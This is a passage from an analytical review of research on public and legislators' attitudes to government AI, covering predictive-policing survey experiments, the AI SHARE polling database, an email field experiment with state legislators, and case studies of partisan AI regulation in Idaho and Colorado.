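Given recent police violence, the team expected people to prefer a tool that checks officers over one that directs officers towards the public. On average, respondents had no preference, and the estimated differences were close to zero on all four questions. Republicans leaned towards predictive policing and Democrats towards the review of officers, but the difference between the parties was clear only on the question about support (p = 0.008).

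More surprisingly, strong Democrats supported predictive policing more than strong Republicans did, with average ratings of 2.99 and 2.70, and the review of officers more too, at 3.08 and 2.58. Yet Democrats felt about 16 points colder towards the police than Republicans did on a 100-point scale. Schiff and colleagues suggest that Democrats may like AI more in general, that they may think a biased algorithm is better than a biased officer, or that criticism of predictive policing may not have spread far beyond academics and activists.

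A simpler explanation may be that Republicans' dislike of the FBI pulled down their average support for predictive policing. These averages combine the sheriff and FBI scenarios, and Republicans reacted worse to the FBI on all four questions. Comparing the parties only among people who read about a sheriff would show how much of the gap remains.

The earlier experiment found the opposite party pattern, which is another reason for caution. In 2019, conservatives felt more favourable than liberals towards the algorithms in almost every group. Several things had changed by the winter of 2021–22, including the president's party, the survey panel, the policy area and the wording ("artificial intelligence" instead of a predictive algorithm). Neither study can establish which of these changes mattered, but together the results are evidence against the idea that either the left or the right consistently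 likes government AI more.

Race made less difference than the team expected. Compared with other respondents, Black respondents showed less support for predictive policing relative to the review of officers (p = 0.049), but their answers on trust, tax and data showed no such difference. One borderline result among four questions is weak evidence. The team also pre-registered a comparison between white and non-white respondents, and later narrowed it to Black respondents because of their particular history with the police.

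### An agency that admits it lacks expertise

Telling people that the agency lacked resources and expertise had no measurable effect, whether the agency was the sheriff's office or the FBI. In the FBI scenarios, a rough 95% interval for the effect on trust, calculated from the published standard error, runs from −0.14 to 0.09 points. That interval excludes a drop in trust as large as the increase associated with the sheriff's office.

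Schiff and colleagues worry that citizens cannot hold agencies to account if they ignore whether an agency is able to use AI well. The worry is reasonable, but the test was mild. The agency admitted that it lacked the capacity to use AI well, which may have seemed honest, and it expected to improve. The comparison group read nothing about capacity, so some participants may have assumed that a sheriff's office had no AI experts. A stronger test would compare an agency that has trained staff with one that plans to use the tool without them.

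The team also suggests that the US government could direct more of its AI funding to local agencies, because the public trusts them more, though they acknowledge that these agencies often lack the expertise. Since the extra trust came mostly from Republicans, the case for this policy is weaker than the overall average implies.

### From scenarios to people's own cases

Bias lowered opinions by 0.23 to 0.31 standard deviations in the public services experiment, and replacing the FBI with a sheriff raised trust by 0.24 in the policing experiment. These effects are similar in size, but the experiments had different baselines, so the figures don't show that the choice of agency matters about as much as bias. Every policing scenario included a warning about errors and privacy, while the control group in the public services experiment read about no failure. To compare the two influences, researchers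 would have to vary both bias and agency in one survey.

More recent evidence from the United Kingdom supports the finding on transparency. *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a working paper by Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), reports a pre-registered experiment with scenarios about tax, welfare and bail, including some in which humans ran the service. When AI made a service more efficient, trust in government rose, but people felt they had less control. When the scenarios stressed that people could not understand the AI's decisions, challenge them or undo the government's reliance on AI, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply. Schiff's 2019 survey did not measure trust in government.

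It also makes the weak result for human responsiveness harder to interpret. People may accept losing a conversation with an official as long as they can still appeal, and the 2019 survey did not separate the two. Wuttke and colleagues expect public opinion to worsen as governments come to depend on AI, a pattern they call "failure by success". Their experiment measured reactions at one point in time, so this remains a prediction.

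All three experiments told respondents about the AI and, in many cases, what was wrong with it. A parent under investigation gets no such explanation and may never learn that an algorithm scored her family, let alone whether it is biased. Her opinion probably depends more on how her caseworker treats her and what happens to her children. Short scenarios are better evidence about people who read in the news that a county's algorithm is biased. These people are an important group because they vote and most of them will never deal with the system themselves.

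What these people read may also be a poor guide to how a particular system performs. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment with a real child protection algorithm. In the control group, Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children suffered more harm than others. When caseworkers had access to the algorithm, these disparities fell by half. Some US states had held back from using such tools because they feared building in bias, and a voter who had read only that child welfare algorithms are biased might have opposed this one. The success of one tool does not show that other tools are safe, and the experiment measured harm to children, not public opinion. Researchers could use the same design to study how real encounters shape attitudes by interviewing families whose cases were handled with and without the algorithm.

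### Can ethics audits raise trust?

If bias and secrecy lower trust, outside audits or public commitments to ethical standards might restore some of it. Kaylyn Schiff is studying this with Alex Wilhelm, Daniel Schiff and Tyler Girard in a working paper, "Certifying Trust". Her February 2024 CV listed it as work in progress on ethics audits, and the team later added ethics commitments to the title. Daniel Schiff's April 2026 CV lists talks on the paper in 2024 and 2025, but no published article.

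Daniel Schiff has since taken up the question for private companies. According to the Quello Center's *Does Responsible AI Pay?*, an announcement of one of his talks, this work includes survey experiments in the United States and Germany on companies' ethics strategies, and a study of how people's use of Claude and ChatGPT changed after Anthropic and OpenAI made contrasting decisions in a dispute with the Pentagon over military safeguards. The announcement gives no results. Usage data would show what people did, not just what they said they would do, but many things besides ethics affect which chatbot people use. Results for companies also may not apply to government, because a family under investigation cannot switch child welfare agencies the way a customer can switch chatbots.

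## What the public and lawmakers want from AI regulation

Experiments on child welfare or policing measure how people react to one system, while polls cover the broader question of what government should do about AI, both in companies and in its own offices. *What Does the Public Think About AI* (Dreksler, Law et al., 2025) reviewed these polls, mostly from the United States and the United Kingdom. Both Schiffs were among its six authors, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, published it. A few months later, *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare et al., 2025) summarised the review for the Brookings Institution.

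### Broad support for regulation, little trust in regulators

In both countries, more people worry about AI than welcome it. In August 2023, 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use, up from 38% in December 2022, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. In another US survey, in January 2023, however, the largest group (46%) expected AI to do equal amounts of harm and good.

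People worry more about jobs in general than about their own. In 2023, 53% of American adults expected AI to increase unemployment. In early 2025, only 31% were worried that their own type of work would be automated in their lifetime, up from 23% in 2021.

Supporters of regulation usually outnumber opponents by a wide margin. Between 2020 and 2022, the share of people who thought AI needed regulation rose from 57% to 66% in the US and from 66% to 80% in the UK. But in May 2023, only 18% of British adults were confident that technology companies would develop AI responsibly, and more than two thirds had little or no confidence that their government could regulate it effectively. Later that year, 73% of Americans and 76% of Britons agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI for safety.

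Support also depends on how strong a measure people are asked about. In 2021 O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, whose survey the review cites, found far less support for government regulation of AI than for its "careful management". For most specific uses, just under half of the American public wanted regulation, and many people took no side. The exception was autonomous weapons, which a clear majority wanted regulated.

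### AI SHARE and the trouble with comparing polls

In July 2023, 82% of American voters agreed that technology executives cannot be trusted to regulate their own industry. Three months later, 48% of American adults said they trusted technology companies to make sure their AI was safe, and 44% did not. Advocates on either side could cite one of these polls, but opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in three months. Respondents in the first poll were given a negative statement about self-regulation to agree with, while the question in the second was about safety.

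AI SHARE, the database that GRAIL built with colleagues at other universities, should make such differences easier to find. Its first version holds 1,872 questions from 218 studies conducted between 2014 and 2023. It lists each study's sample size, country and recruitment method, and each question's topic, type of AI and sector, such as health care or policing.

In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 55% of Americans supported a federal agency for AI similar to the Food and Drug Administration, and 41% opposed one. In April, Elsey and Moss found 70% in favour. With both questions coded under the same topic in the database, a researcher could compare their wording and samples before concluding that support had risen 15 points in three months. The database does not convert the answers to a common scale, so the researcher still has to judge whether the questions measure the same thing.

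The database also shows that the field is uneven in how it samples people and what it asks them. Of 112 studies with usable information on sampling, 43% recruited people online without quotas or adjustments to make the sample resemble the population. Only 18% used probability samples, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. About 88% of questions in the public surveys concerned what people believe or know, 4% how they feel, and 7% what they do.

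Dreksler and colleagues list further gaps. They knew of no long-running tracker of American attitudes to AI, though a German project surveyed a thousand people a month between 2020 and 2024. Polls rarely mention what a policy would cost. Few researchers have studied how AI ranks against other political issues or whether opinions about it affect how people vote.

The Brookings summary describes the review as "comprehensive", but the full version describes it as largely non-systematic. The review's findings on regulation do not come from the AI SHARE database. They rely heavily on polling firms, think tanks and government surveys, while 92% of the public surveys in AI SHARE are academic. Until AI SHARE covers more commercial polls, it will be least useful for checking the figures that politicians and journalists tend to quote.

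### Stories and fact sheets for state legislators

Lawmakers hear about AI from advocates as well as voters. In late 2021, Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to test what gets lawmakers' attention, emailing about 7,300 state legislative offices across the United States. They published the pre-registered field experiment in 2023 as *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*.

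The emails varied at random in two ways. Some told a story, some offered expert information with fact sheets, and the control version only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each email also presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics, which made six versions. One story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Every email included an invitation to a webinar for legislators that December.

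The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone clicked through to the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. These are relative increases, so if a hypothetical 100 offices in 1,000 had engaged with the control email, 128 would have engaged with expert information and 134 with a story. Emails with an ethical focus drew as much interest as those with an economic focus.

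The result is useful evidence that a technical subject does not need a technical pitch. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), a public account of the experiment, puts the gain from stories at 30%. It calls stories "at least as persuasive as expert information" and suggests that they help legislators get up to speed quickly. The result is narrower than this account, because the experiment measured attention and did not test what anyone learned or whether anyone changed their mind. In busy offices, the clicks may also have come from aides rather than legislators.

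Offices in well-resourced legislatures engaged more than those in legislatures with few staff and short sessions. Offices in states that had not yet passed AI laws also engaged more. An advocacy group can therefore reach offices in states without AI laws cheaply by email, but it will have more trouble reaching legislatures with the fewest resources.

### The parties in a survey of 129 legislators

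The Schiffs followed up the email campaign with a survey that ran from late 2021 to early 2022. It reused many of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' questions so that researchers could compare legislators with the public. In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Robin Jacobson, a political scientist at the University of Puget Sound, and the Schiffs combined the survey with case studies of state laws.

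Nearly all the legislators (96%) supported careful management of AI, and 65% thought it better to start regulating now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. They were divided over whether to use hard governance, meaning formal government regulation, or soft governance, meaning less formal government oversight.

| Legislators' view | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
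| Social and ethical risks of AI are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer hard governance | 67% | 38% |
| Prefer soft governance | 33% | 53% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous vehicles | 28% | 31% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: police use | 51% | 18% |

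Another 8% of Republicans preferred to leave regulation to industry. Support for building the government's own AI expertise was also 31 percentage points lower among Republicans than among Democrats. Democratic legislators were warier than Republican legislators of police use of AI, whereas among voters, strong Democrats had supported predictive policing more than strong Republicans did.

Only 129 offices answered, a response rate of about 2%. Nobody from California or Texas, the two most populous states, took part. The sample resembled state legislators nationally in sex and length of service, but 65% were Republicans, compared with 54% nationally. More importantly, people who answer an email survey about AI probably care more about AI than their colleagues do, and may be more eager to regulate it.

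Because the sample was small, the survey is much better evidence that the parties disagreed about how to regulate AI than that they agreed about whether to start now. The percentages imply about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. With groups of that size, the 29-point gap on hard governance has a rough 95% interval of 12 to 46 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But a gap on whether to start regulating now would have had to reach about 18 points to be statistically significant.

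### Four partisan triggers in Idaho and Colorado

Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can set off a party fight over a new issue: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part, and which policy subsystem the issue joins. A policy subsystem is the set of officials, interest groups and experts who regularly deal with a field such as criminal justice or insurance, along with their settled ideas about it. If the subsystem is already polarised, the new issue can become divided along the same lines.

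AI could belong to many subsystems, so advocates can pursue a goal in whichever existing field has the most favorable politics. The authors call this "subsystem shopping." It resembles venue shopping, an older idea in political science, in which advocates choose between institutions such as courts and committees. A subsystem shopper may stay with the same committee but persuade its members that the bill is about a different issue.

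Two of their cases had opposite outcomes.

| | Idaho, pretrial risk assessment, 2019 | Colorado, insurance pricing, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Secret algorithms | Racial discrimination |
| Tool | Public access to documents about the algorithm | Insurers test their own systems and report the results |
| Participants | Bail industry in favour, criminal defence lawyers against | Civil rights and consumer groups in favour, insurers against |
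| Subsystem | Government use of technology | Insurance and consumer protection |
| Vote | Unanimous | Party line |

Idaho's bill on algorithms that help courts decide which defendants to release before trial originally required proof that these tools were free of bias. One legislator denied that the racial bias existed. A representative of the state's criminal defence lawyers said the existing bail system was unfair, and that worries about algorithms were speculative by comparison. The Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then emphasised transparency, saying "at a minimum we need to see inside the black box". After the bill narrowly passed committee, legislators removed the bias requirement. The final law gave the public access to documents about the tools, with no exception for trade secrets.

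The bail industry had a commercial reason to help with the bill, because companies that insure bail lose business when courts release people without it. The head of their trade association was central to drafting the bill. Another witness, from the American Civil Liberties Union, described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. That testimony connected the courts' software to a wider problem with government technology, which interested legislators who had opposed the bill.

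The debate in Colorado was a familiar one. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. The parties argued over how much racial bias existed in insurance and whether the market or the government should correct it. Democrats passed the bill, which had no enforcement provisions, over Republican opposition.

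The four triggers describe these debates well, but the comparison cannot show which mattered most, because all four differed between the states, as did party control. Idaho's bill came from a Republican in a Republican-dominated legislature, which made it easier for Republicans to support, and Democrats already leaned towards regulation. Colorado's 2022 facial recognition law, which paused new purchases by police and schools, is a closer comparison. It was stricter than the insurance law but still won some Republican votes, so a strict tool does not guarantee a party-line vote. All six academics who testified supported the law. The only two witnesses against it came from a security industry association and Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. Law enforcement groups, whose members use the technology, were divided.

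The evidence for deliberate shopping is weaker. Hearing records show that Chaney changed the argument after meeting resistance, which could have been a planned move to a safer argument or an ordinary compromise. Interviews with the sponsor and the lobbyists might show which it was. The study also covers only bills that passed. If arguments about race or strict tools stopped other AI bills before a final vote, the sample would understate how often partisanship prevents regulation.

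### Is AI regulation becoming a partisan issue?

Jacobson and colleagues argue that the opportunity for bipartisan action narrowed after 2022. Their survey and cases end that year, so they rely on other evidence. They point to changes in Washington, such as the renaming of the AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and cite the 2025 review by Dreksler and colleagues for growing party divides in public opinion. On governance, however, Dreksler and colleagues wrote only that "we may see more politicisation of AI issues in the future".

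Among local officials, however, the partisan gap on AI regulation narrowed over one year. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, put the same questions to about 500 elected officials in spring 2022 and again in spring 2023. As ChatGPT brought AI to wide attention, Republican support for government regulation of AI rose from 43% to 68% and Democratic support from 75% to 84%, halving the gap from 32 points to 16.

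The parties' early agreement also did not extend to local officials, who were far apart in 2022, only months after state legislators had shown no significant party gap on whether to start regulating. The wording of the questions may explain part of the difference. Local officials were asked about regulation "by the government", and Republicans may object more to the government as regulator than to the rules. Hatz and colleagues likewise found that the parties held similar views on most of AI's likely effects but disagreed more about policies.

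In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* survey asked 1,330 American adults about AI regulation. It found that 65% thought the government had done too little, while only 8% thought it had done too much. Those who thought it had done too little included 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans. Some of the 24-point gap between the parties may reflect who was in office, since Democrats have more reason to fault the government under a Republican president.

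The survey also asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Donald Trump. Among Democrats, 73% said yes, compared with 8% of Republicans. This 65-point gap was the smallest party gap among the eight issues tested, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. It is still large, and it suggests that opinion could divide quickly if party leaders took opposing positions on AI.

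People who want more regulation can still disagree about its form. Someone who wants a warning label and someone who wants a licensing agency can both answer "too little". Legislators can also agree at first and divide later. In 2019, both parties in Illinois supported a law requiring employers to tell applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required employers who relied solely on AI to choose candidates for in-person interviews to report the race and ethnicity of applicants. A small group of Republicans voted against the amendment, even though it had no enforcement provisions. Jacobson and colleagues say the earlier kind of agreement may be a "pseudo-consensus", because Democrats may see a mild law as a first step and Republicans may see it as a way to avoid a stronger one.

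Newer findings differ on how much political identity affects how people want AI to be regulated. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, asking them to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory plans. The plans varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Respondents chose plans that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than plans that put innovation first. Americans also preferred government authority to company self-regulation. Preferences did not differ between left and right, but that result pools all seven countries, including China, and could hide a split between American parties.

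Job losses from AI seem to divide people more. Dolan (2026) reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that Borwein, Magistro and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 people in the United States and Canada. People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that would slow or prevent job losses, while optimists preferred retraining and other help for workers to adapt. These beliefs lined up with party preferences. The Annenberg survey fits this pattern, with 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans worried about losing their job or working hours to AI.

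State legislators are now proposing many AI bills that require a choice of policy tools. Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study*, classified 61.7% of state AI bills as regulatory. One in four only set up task forces, studies or reports, which a legislator can support without choosing a tool. Matching this classification, or the bills in GRAIL's AGORA archive, to roll-call votes would directly test Jacobson and colleagues' account. If they are right, the parties should vote together on studies and disclosure rules and split more often over binding requirements, even in states where both say they want AI regulated.
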